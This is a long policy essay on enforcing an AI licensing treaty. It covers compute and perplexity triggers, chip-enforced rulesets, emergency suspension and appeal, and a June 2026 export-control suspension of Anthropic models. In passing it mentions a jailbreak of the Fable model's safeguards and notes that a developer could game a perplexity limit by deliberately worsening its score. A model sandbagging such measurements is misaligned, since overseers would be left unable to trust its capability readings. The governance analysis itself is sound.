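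A complaint from independent inspectors might have been harder to dismiss than one from three governments with their own quarrel with Iran, because Russia and China could not have objected to the inspectors' past conduct. Russia and China might still have found another objection, as Russia did when the OPCW's experts named Syria.

The 2015 bargain is also a weak precedent for persuading great powers to join. Russia and China agreed in advance to a procedure that could be used only against Iran, then refused the result when it went against their interests. The home states of the leading AI developers would have to accept a rule aimed at their own companies. They might agree if a simple majority could reject a finding, since eight of 15 votes are within reach when the evidence is weak, but they are unlikely to agree if five rivals could prevent any finding from being rejected.

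## Automatic technical triggers

Under reverse voting, a board can still spare a licensee if enough members vote to do so. An automatic trigger is a measured threshold that brings a consequence without a further decision by the board or anyone else, much as a fuse cuts off a circuit when the current gets too high. The Kyoto Protocol was only partly automatic. Governments had fixed the penalties in advance, but the enforcement branch still had to decide whether each country was in noncompliance.

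A trigger has five parts: a quantity, a meter that measures it, a threshold, a consequence, and a procedure for changing any of the other four. Most AI proposals leave at least one of these unspecified.

### What happened when banks got triggers

The United States has run a complete system of this kind for its banks since the early 1990s. In the 1980s, supervisors let hundreds of insolvent savings institutions stay open, hoping they would recover. Many got worse, and the clean-up cost taxpayers more than $120 billion. In 1991 Congress passed a law that requires supervisors to act when a bank's capital, which absorbs its losses, falls below set levels. The table shows the simplest of the original measures, capital as a share of assets. Banks also had to meet ratios that weighted their assets by risk.

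| Category | Capital as a share of assets | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 5% or more | No restrictions |
| Adequately capitalised | 4% to 5% | The bank needed permission to take deposits through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 4% | The bank had to file a recovery plan and limit its growth |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 3% | The supervisor had to do more, such as making the bank sell shares |
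| Critically undercapitalised | 2% or less | The supervisor had 90 days to put the bank into receivership or a similar process |

Each bank's category is based on the financial report it files every quarter, which examiners check. Regulators set most of the thresholds, but only Congress can change the consequences of crossing them. Even for banks in the lowest category, the law allows a different action if the supervisor and the deposit insurer agree that it would work better.

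The rules seem to have changed how banks behaved before they reached any trigger. The economists Raj Aggarwal and Kevin Jacques found that banks raised their capital ratios in the rules' first years without taking on more credit risk. But the rules did much less for banks already in trouble. More than 300 banks failed between 2008 and 2010. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in 2011 that every bank that had gone through the procedure for lack of capital and then failed had cost the deposit insurance fund money. As a share of assets, those losses were about as large as the losses from failed banks that had never gone through it.

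The auditors explained that capital is a lagging measure. Bad loans, weak earnings and poor management usually show up before capital falls, and by the time it does, a bank may be beyond help. Supervisors had the power to act on those earlier signs but did not use it consistently. The auditors also tested other indicators and found that a bank's asset quality and ready cash helped predict failure. Regulators replied that the rules still encouraged banks to raise capital and made closures more orderly.

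Silicon Valley Bank is a more recent example. Its reported capital ratios put it in the top category when customers withdrew $42 billion on 9 March 2023, and regulators closed it the next day. The official measure of capital left out most of the fall in the market value of its bonds.

The IndyMac case shows how an automatic consequence can lead officials to distort the measurement that triggers it. In May 2008 an official at its federal supervisor let IndyMac, a large California mortgage lender, count $18 million that it had just received as if the money had arrived by the end of March. This kept the bank in the top category on paper, but it failed in July. The Treasury's inspector general disclosed the backdating that December. The 1991 law had left the supervisor little choice about what to do with a weak bank, so the official helped IndyMac by improving its reported figures instead. A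 home state that could not protect its licensee in a vote would have the same reason to press the people who take the measurements.

### Training compute

Compute, the number of operations that a training run uses, avoids the worst weakness of bank capital as a trigger, which is delay. A developer has to use the compute before the finished model exists, and the running total can only go up. If compute is measured and reported daily, the trigger can fire during the run instead of a quarter later.

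Scher and colleagues' draft treaty sets the threshold for approval and monitoring at 10²² operations and the threshold for a ban at 10²⁴. It also bans keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. This chip limit fits the operation thresholds reasonably well. An H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, so 16 of them working at half that speed would take two years to reach 10²⁴, though only about a week to reach 10²².

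The test case's cap of 10²⁷ operations is a thousand times the 10²⁴ at which that treaty would ban training altogether. Scher and colleagues chose the lower figure because nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous abilities, and they consider a limit that is too high much worse than one that is too low. Their limit is close to the amount of computation used to train models that developers have already released, such as DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴ operations) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10²⁴).

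Better algorithms and data let developers build a more capable model with the same number of operations, so a fixed compute limit gets looser every year. The draft treaty therefore also restricts research on training methods and lets the parties change the thresholds. But the United States and China would both have to agree to a change, so whichever of them benefits from the looser limit could block a tighter one.

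The other difficulty is deciding which operations belong in the total. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* notes that pretraining made up 90–99% of training compute when the EU was drafting its AI Act. Developers now also use compute to generate artificial training data, to train models on other models' outputs, and for reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Epoch AI finds that regulations often leave this compute out. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, raised a related worry as companies turned to models that reason at length before they answer. Much of that extra computing happens when people use the model, so a cap on training compute would not cover it.

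Measuring total computing also takes more than measuring power use. In the method that Baker and colleagues describe, power and other sensors give an estimate of how much work a data centre could have done. Inspectors then rerun samples of the declared work on a small secure cluster to check that the developer really did it, and see whether the declared jobs add up to the estimate. If they don't, some computing is unaccounted for. Engineers still have to work out how to predict a job's power use accurately and build sensors that both sides trust.

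### Predicting text as a measure of capability

A trigger could instead respond to how capable a model is. *People must remain in control of the future*, published by OpenAI on 30 November 2026 and written by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Developers would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each limit.

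Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity as the yardstick. It measures how well a model predicts text that it has not seen. A language model reads text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. If the model gave probability pᵢ to the token that actually came next at position *i*, its average loss over N tokens is:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

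Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0. A loss of 0.7 gives a perplexity of about 2, so on average the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

The idea came from OpenAI's chief scientist eight days earlier. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most of a modern model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a huge body of data, and that the techniques developers add later mainly harness that intelligence. He expects new and transformative abilities when the logarithm of perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. He wants developers to promise not to cross agreed limits until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring models, such as a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning.

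Pretraining loss is an attractive trigger because it improves smoothly, so licensees can predict when they will reach a limit. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2025) examines why loss is easier to predict from the scale of training than multiple-choice test scores. A test score also depends on how much probability the model gives to particular wrong answers, which fluctuates. But the abilities that a limit is meant to control are closer to test scores than to loss.

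OpenAI's own figures show how far perplexity can diverge from capability. The company published perplexity scores for 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) points out from the graph that pretraining improved little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress between them came from training after pretraining and from the shift to reasoning models. A perplexity limit set just below GPT-4's score would not have been triggered during most of that progress.

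Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. OpenAI would have taken 11 months to cross Pachocki's window of 0.02 at the earlier rate, but would take about seven weeks at the recent one. The IAEA's Board took more than two years after the Director General's report on Iran to make its first referral, so any procedure that waits for a meeting after each reading would be too slow for this measure.

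Small measurement errors also matter more at that pace, because an error of 0.01 equals about three weeks of progress. OpenAI measured its models on text from its own codebase and, according to thezvi, acknowledges that the sample is small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the sudden bend in the curve could be a measurement artifact. Thezvi doubts this but does not rule it out.

Companies' scores are not directly comparable either. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) explains that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000-word passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,000. If one splits the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 2,000, their losses per token are 0.77 and 0.50. A limit of 0.70 would stop only the second developer, although the models are equally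 good. The proposal's defenders are right that this is easy to correct. The rule could, for example, divide the total loss by the number of words. But the correction has to be in the rule before any model is near the limit, because adjusting it later would mean arguing about which company to stop.

Anthropic responded on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, published its loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. He considers loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. He argues that it is easy to game and, because it leaves out reinforcement learning, misses much of what makes a model capable. He also argues that a limit on loss would push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning.

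Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, thinks a developer could game a perplexity measure by worsening its score while barely reducing the abilities it cares about. Davidmanheim agrees that this would be simple for a developer set on sabotaging its result on a known text, but thinks most other plausible measures would be easier to manipulate. It would help if the secretariat chose secret test texts and ran the tests itself, because a licensing body that relied on a developer's own perplexity score could not easily tell whether the developer had worsened it on purpose.

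OpenAI's proposal specifies what to measure and part of how to measure it. As Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the proposal does not name a first limit, anyone to check compliance, or a consequence for breaking the rules. A numerical limit also automates only the decision to stop development. People would still have to decide when monitoring has improved enough to resume, and the disagreements between rivals on a board would return then. Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone knows how to gather strong evidence that it is safe to resume.

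Perplexity would probably work better as one of several signals than as the sole basis for a finding of noncompliance. The bank auditors reached a similar view about capital. They wanted to keep it but thought supervisors also needed other indicators.

### Chips that enforce the rule

With a trigger based on compute or perplexity, someone still has to act when the measurement crosses the threshold. Special hardware could make the consequence automatic as well. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a technology called FlexHEG, in which a second processor, sealed with the AI chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure, can report on what the chip has done or limit what it will do. Such a chip could block training beyond a set number of operations unless the model had passed certain safety checks.

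In a verification-based agreement, these chips would only provide evidence, and states would respond to a breach by other means. In a ruleset-based agreement, the chips themselves would block forbidden work, so a run would stop at the limit without anyone having to find the licensee in noncompliance.

States therefore vote on the rules instead of on each breach. Each chip accepts a new ruleset only if the ruleset carries enough cryptographic signatures, which are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce. In Aarne and Petrie's simplest version, every state on a short list of "approvers" must sign. The alternative is a "k of n" system, in which a change needs at least *k* of the *n* votes and some states may have more votes than others.

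Suppose a group holding *b* votes refuses to sign. The others have *n* − *b* votes, and the change fails if that is less than *k*. The group can therefore block any change if *b* is greater than *n* − *k*. (Aarne and Petrie put the figure at *n* − *k* votes, but with exactly that many missing, the other *k* can still sign.) On the 15-state board, with one vote each, the effects would be:

| Signatures needed (*k*) | Smallest group that can block | Unaligned states the rivals need to tighten the rule | Unaligned states the home state's bloc needs to loosen it |
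|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 3 | 4 |
| 10 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| 11 | 5 | 6 | Impossible |
| 12 | 4 | Impossible | Impossible |
| 15 | 1 | Impossible | Impossible |

Any major state without enough votes to block a change would have to worry that the others might vote together against it. They could, for example, slow down a type of chip that only that state uses, or try to force it to share its technology. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect large states to insist on a veto. They suggest that smaller states could act together as one approver, so that they too have a reason to join. They add that one advantage of supermajorities is that a group could restrain a single state that was becoming too powerful. A government might accept a supermajority rule if it could not tell whether it would be the one restrained.

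A veto does less damage here than in a vote on a breach, because the home state could use it to block a lower cap but not to exempt its own licensee from the existing one. The veto becomes a problem when the risks change. Aarne and Petrie note that when every approver must consent, the most risk-tolerant one effectively sets the level of risk, and that adding approvers slows agreement.

In the basic design, each ruleset also expires after a fixed time, such as three months, and a chip locks down if its owner has not installed a new one. An approver with a veto could therefore refuse to sign any new ruleset, which would shut down everyone's chips, and demand concessions. Aarne and Petrie would let a smaller share of the approvers than a new ruleset requires, perhaps a majority, extend the current one. If that share is very low, a few states could keep extending old rules for their own use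 after agreeing to stricter ones. If it is high, a minority could again threaten a shutdown to win concessions. Some people might welcome that because they think frontier development should continue only with the consent of every major stakeholder.

One way to soften a lockdown is to let chips whose authorization has expired keep basic permissions, such as running small computations and models that authorities have already judged safe. Another is a ratchet, under which rules can only become more permissive, so that no one has to fear an abusive update. But governments then could not tighten the rules when new evidence of danger appeared.

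#### Operating licences

A second kind of hardware control is closer to an ordinary licence. Each chip would need a signed operating licence that expires, and the chip would stop working if nobody renewed the licence. The effect on findings of noncompliance depends on who can sign. In one version, the government of the place where the chip is used signs. In the test case that is the home state, which could keep signing for its own licensee whatever the evidence. In another version, any one of several major states can sign, so no state can be cut off unless all of them agree. This protects owners against abuse, but it also lets a single friendly state keep a guilty licensee's chips running.

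A licensing body could require a majority of its board to approve each licence renewal. Inaction would then stop the licensee, which is the reverse of the IAEA's rule. But frequent renewals would also stop many compliant licensees. Suppose that eight of the 15 states must sign, that the home state and its three allies always do, that the five rivals never do, and that each of the six unaligned states judges correctly 80% of the time. A compliant licensee then gets the four unaligned signatures it needs 90% of the time. If the licence comes up every three months and the states judge afresh each time, its chance of passing four renewals in a row is only 66%. About one compliant licensee in three would lose the use of its chips within a year. Renewing automatically unless the board has found noncompliance would avoid this, but the chips would then only enforce the finding, and the board would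 still have to make it.

#### What the hardware cannot do

Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that to enforce every rule on its own, a chip would need a program that could tell from technical information alone whether any given computation was dangerous. That may be impossible, partly because the harm often depends on what people do with the results. The drafters would also have to write precise rules about technology that its developers do not yet fully understand. A more realistic ruleset might block a few clearly dangerous kinds of training and require developers to share verifiable test results for the rest. People would then have to judge those test results.

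They do not expect the seals to be trustworthy without supervision, so inspectors would still have to track chips and visit sites. Existing commercial security features are probably too weak for rival states to rely on, and a new design would need an open international review. Governments would also have to deal with the large stock of ordinary chips that lack the feature, and with states that can make their own chips. Such a state could leave gradually by producing ordinary chips, though this would give the others some warning.

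Aarne and Petrie worry most about a state secretly freeing itself from the rules while the others remain bound. If that state could also veto updates, it could block a fix, and the possibility of this might make a ruleset unacceptable to the major powers. They think an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable, because a state that caught another cheating could stop complying at once. Baker and colleagues urge similar caution about monitoring devices that can also enforce rules, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. In the near future, chips that supply evidence for a licensing body's finding are therefore a better prospect than chips that replace the finding.

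### The test case under a trigger

The simplest trigger for the test case would fire when the meter at the data centre reads more than the cap of 10²⁷ operations. The meter has a standard error of 0.15 × 10²⁷, so a compliant run can produce a reading above the cap. If the true size of a run is *t* and the trigger is at *c*, both in units of 10²⁷, the chance that it fires is:

P = 1 − Φ((*c* − *t*) / 0.15)

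Φ(*z*) is the chance that a normally distributed error is less than *z* standard errors above the average. For a compliant run at 0.9 and a trigger at the cap, *z* is 0.1 / 0.15, or 0.67, and the trigger fires 25% of the time. Moving the trigger up gives:

| Trigger set at (× 10²⁷) | Fires on a lawful run of 0.9 | Fires on a run of 1.2 | Fires on a run of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (the cap) | 25% | 91% | Above 99.9% |
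| 1.1 | 9% | 75% | 99.6% |
| 1.2 | 2.3% | 50% | 98% |
| 1.3 | 0.4% | 25% | 91% |

A trigger set at the cap would stop many compliant licensees. If ten licensees each made one lawful run at 0.9 times the cap in a year, there would be a 95% chance of at least one false alarm. Setting the trigger at 1.3 times the cap cuts that chance to about 4%, but the trigger then misses 75% of runs that exceed the cap by a fifth. Any setting in between reduces one error only by increasing the other, as with the voting thresholds.

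Licensees would plan their runs around the trigger, wherever the treaty set it. With the trigger at the cap, a careful developer that wanted no more than a 1% chance of setting it off would have to plan a run of about 0.65 times the cap, losing a third of what its licence allows. With the trigger at 1.3 times the cap, a less scrupulous developer could use the margin for error as extra allowance, planning a run of 1.1 times the cap with only a 9% chance of being caught.

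Better meters reduce errors more than any choice of trigger setting. If resident evaluators cut the standard error to 0.05 × 10²⁷, a trigger at 1.1 would catch 98% of runs of 1.2 and would fire on about one lawful run of 0.9 in 30,000. But all licensees need the better meters. With the trigger at the cap, a lawful run of 0.9 would set it off 2.3% of the time at a site with the better meters and 25% of the time at a site with the old ones. Under the same rule, one developer would face about ten times the other's risk of a false alarm, perhaps because its home state had refused to admit the evaluators.

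The consequence could also depend on how high the reading is. A reading above the cap might trigger an immediate inspection, and one above 1.3 an immediate pause. A lawful run of 0.9 would then have a 25% chance of an inspection but only a 0.4% chance of a pause, while a run of 1.2 would have a 91% chance of an inspection. Neither step would require the six unaligned states to vote against a powerful government.

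The reading in the test case is 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations. A trigger at the cap fires, but a trigger at 1.3 × 10²⁷ fires only if the licence says "at or above" rather than "above", a distinction a drafter could easily overlook. If the company's 0.4 × 10²⁷ operations of safety testing do not count, the total falls to 0.9 × 10²⁷ and no trigger in the table fires. The meter records operations, and no setting can determine whether safety testing counts as training.

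A treaty could count every operation, which would be the easiest rule to automate, but each safety test would then use up some of the licensee's allowance. A company that used 0.4 × 10²⁷ operations on tests would have only 0.6 × 10²⁷ left for training, so it would have a reason to test less. A better rule would give licensees a separate allowance for safety testing on separately metered machines that they declare in advance. The evaluators would still have to check that the work on those machines was testing, and the governments would still have to agree on what counts as testing.

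## Suspension before judgment, appeal and reinstatement

A meter can show within hours that a run may have passed the cap, but governments may need months to agree on what counts as testing. One option is to decide in two stages. A few officials first order a short suspension on incomplete evidence, and a slower body that more governments trust then decides whether the licensee broke the rules.

American federal judges can similarly issue a temporary restraining order after hearing only one side if waiting for a hearing would cause irreparable harm. The order lapses after at most 14 days unless the judge extends it for good cause or the other side agrees to an extension. Whoever asked for the order must normally deposit money to compensate the other side if the order proves unjustified, although the federal government does not have to.

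A suspension needs less evidence than a revocation because a mistaken one costs less. Let *p* be the chance that the licensee is in breach, *H* the harm from letting a real breach continue until the final decision, and *C* the cost of halting an innocent licensee for the same time. Suspending does less expected harm than waiting when:

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, which is the same as *p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

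If a wrongful suspension is as bad as a missed breach, officials should suspend when a breach is more likely than not. If a wrongful revocation is ten times as bad as a missed breach (Blackstone's ratio), the board needs to be 91% sure before it revokes. A judge who accepted half of the company's claim in the test case would put the chance of a breach at 75%, which is enough to suspend the license but not to revoke it.

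Suppose three officials can suspend a licensee if two of them agree, and each independently judges correctly 80% of the time. They reach the right answer in 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or 89.6%, of cases. The board then decides by nine votes, with the error rates calculated earlier for that threshold.

| Procedure | Guilty licensees halted within days | Innocent licensees halted within days | Guilty licensees found in breach | Innocent licensees found in breach |
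|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials decide for good | 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| Board decides, no suspension | None | None | 90% | 1.7% |
| Officials suspend, then the board decides | 90% | 10% | 90% | 1.7% |

The two-step procedure is as fast as leaving the decision to the officials and as accurate as leaving it to the board, but one innocent suspect in ten loses a few weeks to suspension. The last column also assumes that the board ignores the officials' opinion. If the unaligned states followed the officials in half of all cases, the board would find about 6% of innocent licensees in noncompliance, so the officials should give the board their evidence without a recommendation.

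### Eighteen days in June 2026

The closest case so far to the withdrawal of a frontier AI permission happened in the United States, under an export law. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share one underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable, the public version, had strong safeguards against such use. Mythos had fewer and was available only to a small number of trusted partners.

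Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak that bypassed some of Fable's safeguards. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes a 24-hour scramble in which Amazon's chief executive reportedly took the findings to the Treasury secretary. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, made the decision. His letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June and required an export licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model.

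The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. It applied "until further notice", with criminal and civil penalties for violations, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone.

#### The law and the evidence

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs an export licence and takes effect immediately. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two grounds in the letter. One is a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule against exports that might end up with the military intelligence services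 of certain countries, including China and Russia.

Both are an awkward fit. The intelligence rule names particular countries, while Lutnick's order covered every foreign national. It is also doubtful that someone who types a question into a model on an American server receives an export. Between 2009 and 2014, the Commerce Department advised companies three times that using cloud software remotely was not an export. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) nevertheless found the legal basis plausible, because some of a model's answers might count as controlled technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* replies that Lutnick restricted the models themselves and named no particular kind of answer.

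The two sides also disagreed about the facts. Rozenshtein reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak amounted to a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. It later ran the same tasks on other models and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models found the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could produce the one demonstration of an attack.

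Anthropic is an interested party, but officials could have checked its claim in a few days. Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary in charge of export controls, told Congress that the decision "was based on our evaluation of the risks" (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the department's AI testing centre, CAISI.

#### Review and return

Almost nobody outside the Commerce Department could review the order in time. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary applications for export licences, but Kessler said letters like Lutnick's do not need their approval. The govinfo text of the 2018 act exempts most export control decisions from the general law on judicial review of agencies. BIS rules allow many of the bureau's decisions to be appealed to the Under Secretary, who is Kessler.

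People can still sue on the ground that an agency has exceeded its powers. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, did so on 23 June. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the company claimed "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm from the shutdown. It dropped the case once access returned, according to its lawyers' *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), so the court never ruled on whether the order was lawful.

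Any short suspension can escape review like this, because it ends before a court is ready to rule. In a separate dispute, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk early in 2026, and a federal judge did not rule the label unlawful until late August, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). An AI treaty should therefore let a suspended licensee pursue its appeal and seek compensation after the suspension has ended.

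Access returned in stages. On 26 June Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of approved organisations from the restrictions on Mythos. Mythos, the less protected model, came back first because the government knew who would be using it. Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests. Anthropic says CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. Lutnick lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and customers regained access the next day.

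Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models, faster warnings about jailbreaks, and computing power for its tests, all of which go well beyond the flaw that Amazon found. In a licensing regime, the prospect of such concessions would give officials a reason to suspend a company, so the conditions for reinstatement should concern only the suspected breach.

#### How others judged it

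The government could say it acted before anyone did damage. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported abilities gave the government a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. Even *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a hostile account from the Center for American Progress, accepts that the order may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

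Most of the criticism was about procedure. CEPA, a policy institute, objected that the government had reviewed Fable before its launch and then disabled it within a day of a company's complaint. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that the government had published neither the order nor its reasons, and that nobody knew why it had singled out Anthropic. Officials said the order was unrelated to their other quarrels with the company, but Rozenshtein reports that they had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, and that the defence secretary publicly celebrated the order. If the test is whether the same file would lead to the same result for another developer, the order looks partial, even if the danger was real.

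Rasser wants Congress to create an agency that could review an urgent threat in 72 hours and then issue a temporary order. Outside experts would check the claim, and the agency would have to publish a written decision within 30 days. If it missed a deadline, the order would lapse. He answers the objection that nobody can evaluate a frontier model in three days by saying the agency would only need to check one specific claim against tests it had already run.

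Rasser's timetable would have let the June order run for its full 18 days. Its scope would have differed, because he proposes a scale of responses on which a narrow jailbreak calls for a patch and monitoring. The government would also have had to give written reasons. Rep. Lieu's office's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes a bill that would make developers keep the technical means to slow or shut down their most powerful systems, and would let the homeland security secretary order them to do so.

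### Emergency powers in MIRI's draft treaty

Scher and colleagues would let the Director-General, the head of their treaty's technical body, act immediately when "inaction poses a security risk". The Director-General could change the computing thresholds, the number of chips that a cluster may contain without monitoring, or the boundaries of restricted research. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it, and either the United States or China could block approval by withholding consent.

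Both powers have a reason to tolerate quick action by the Director-General, because any limit they dislike expires within a month. Neither could easily punish the official afterwards, since the council can recall the Director-General only if both powers agree. The weakness is that the Director-General's authority changes the rules for everybody, when the trouble may lie with one developer.

The technical body's other emergency power is to order a pause to a run that shows worrying abilities, without anyone first having to prove a breach. The pause has no expiry date, but either council member can veto it immediately. The American or Chinese government could therefore end a justified pause on one of its own developers within a day. A developer from a smaller country could wait indefinitely under an unjustified pause.

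It would be better to combine the two clauses. A pause on one run would last up to 30 days without any veto, then lapse unless a body that excludes the home state extended it. Scher and colleagues' draft also usefully requires the home state to report and halt any unlawful run it discovers on its territory. Only the technical body can allow the run to resume.

### Seabed mining, where the appeal comes first

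The International Seabed Authority controls mining in the deep seabed beyond any country's jurisdiction. It gives contracts to companies and state enterprises, and each contractor that is not itself a state needs a sponsoring state responsible for supervising it. This arrangement is very close to a home state backing an AI licensee, but the Authority's rules on suspension are almost the opposite of Lutnick's.

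Under Annex III, Article 18 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the International Seabed Authority can suspend or end a contract only if the contractor has ignored warnings and committed "serious, persistent and wilful" violations of the contract's fundamental terms, or has disobeyed a final ruling by the body that settles its disputes. For lesser violations, the Authority can impose a fine. It cannot carry out any of these penalties until the contractor has had a reasonable opportunity to exhaust its remedies in court.

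The exception is an emergency order to prevent serious harm to the marine environment. The Authority's Council of 36 governments can order a contractor to stop or change its operations without waiting for a court. Under the regulations on exploring for metal-rich nodules, the Secretary-General can also take temporary measures until the Council decides, for up to 90 days. The convention as signed in 1982 closely resembled MIRI's clause, because an emergency order expired after 30 days unless the Council confirmed it by consensus.

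A 1994 agreement replaced that voting rule. The Council now decides by two-thirds of those voting, unless a majority within any of its interest groups objects. One group consists of four of the biggest investors in seabed mining, so three of those four governments can block a decision against a contractor.

Article 18 would work badly in the test case. One oversized training run is hardly "persistent", and a company that acted on a plausible reading of its licence has not broken it wilfully, so the Authority could at most fine it. Even a flagrant violator could finish training while its case went through the courts. The rule makes more sense for mining, where a company plans over decades and needs investors who trust its contract.

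In April 2025 The Metals Company, whose subsidiaries hold exploration contracts sponsored by Nauru and Tonga, applied through an American subsidiary for a permit from the United States, which has never joined the convention. That July the Authority's Council asked its Legal and Technical Commission to look into possible noncompliance by contractors. If such an inquiry led to a suspension, Article 18 would still require the Authority to wait for the courts before enforcing it, unless the marine environment was in danger. A contractor with permission from a powerful country outside the convention could start mining in the meantime.

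The drafters let the Authority act before judgment only where delay could do serious harm, and they left contract disputes to the courts. An AI treaty could make the same distinction. A training run above the cap should count as an emergency, because nobody can take back a model once someone has copied it. Action on a late report or an unpaid fee can wait for an appeal.

### Russia and the anti-doping court

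The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), which governments and sports bodies run jointly, checks whether national agencies follow a common anti-doping code. In November 2015 it declared Russia's agency, RUSADA, noncompliant after a commission reported systematic doping in Russian athletics. WADA could impose few penalties itself, and the International Olympic Committee left each sport to decide which Russians could compete at the 2016 Rio Olympics.

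Rules that took effect in April 2018 divided the work between three bodies. An independent committee examines the evidence and recommends a decision. WADA's Executive Committee, whose seats governments and sports bodies share, then makes the decision. If the accused agency objects, the Court of Arbitration for Sport in Switzerland settles the dispute, and the penalties do not apply until it rules.

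The first test of reinstatement was Russia's case. WADA had told Russia to accept publicly that officials had been involved in the doping, and to open its Moscow laboratory. In September 2018 the Executive Committee readmitted RUSADA by nine votes to two, with one abstention. It had accepted softer wording on the first condition and, on the second, a promise to hand over the laboratory's data by the end of the year.

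WADA's experts obtained the data in January 2019. They compared it with a copy a whistleblower had supplied in 2017 and found that someone had deleted and altered records, in some cases only weeks before the handover. WADA had restored Russia's standing before it could check whether Russia would keep its promise. The defence of that choice is that Russia might never have released any data without the offer, and the data helped WADA to pursue individual athletes. WADA could detect the tampering only because it had a second copy, so an AI licensing body should keep its own copies of a licensee's logs, made before any suspicion arises.

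On 9 December 2019 the World Anti-Doping Agency's Executive Committee unanimously adopted four years of sanctions that would keep Russia's flag and anthem out of the Olympics and world championships. RUSADA, Russia's anti-doping agency, disputed them. On 17 December 2020 the Court of Arbitration for Sport agreed that Russia had not handed over authentic data, but it halved the period to two years and softened some of the terms, explaining that the penalties had to be proportionate. Russian athletes competed at the Tokyo and Beijing Games under the initials of their Olympic committee.

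Critics thought the court had let Russia off lightly, and WADA was disappointed, but neither side appealed to the Swiss courts. That is a better result than the OPCW or the aviation council has had with Russia. The court's judges did not represent governments and corrected the penalty without overturning the facts, and Russia's athletes wanted to compete abroad. An AI developer that sells in foreign markets would have a similar reason to accept a ruling, though one that works mainly for its own country's military would not.

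The process would be too slow for AI. Nearly two years passed between WADA's receipt of the data and the start of the penalties, with no interim measure comparable to suspending Russia's flag. WADA could wait because a doped athlete's medal can be given to another athlete years later.

### The test case with a 14-day suspension

Suppose the company in the test case began its run 90 days ago and has used 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations at a steady pace. If nobody stops it, it will use another 0.2 × 10²⁷ in the next 14 days. If a final decision takes 60 days, the total will reach about 2.2 × 10²⁷, more than twice the cap.

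An honest company would lose little training to the suspension. By its own account, it has used 0.9 × 10²⁷ operations for training, which leaves 0.1 × 10²⁷ under the cap. With every machine training at the same pace, it would reach the cap in a week.

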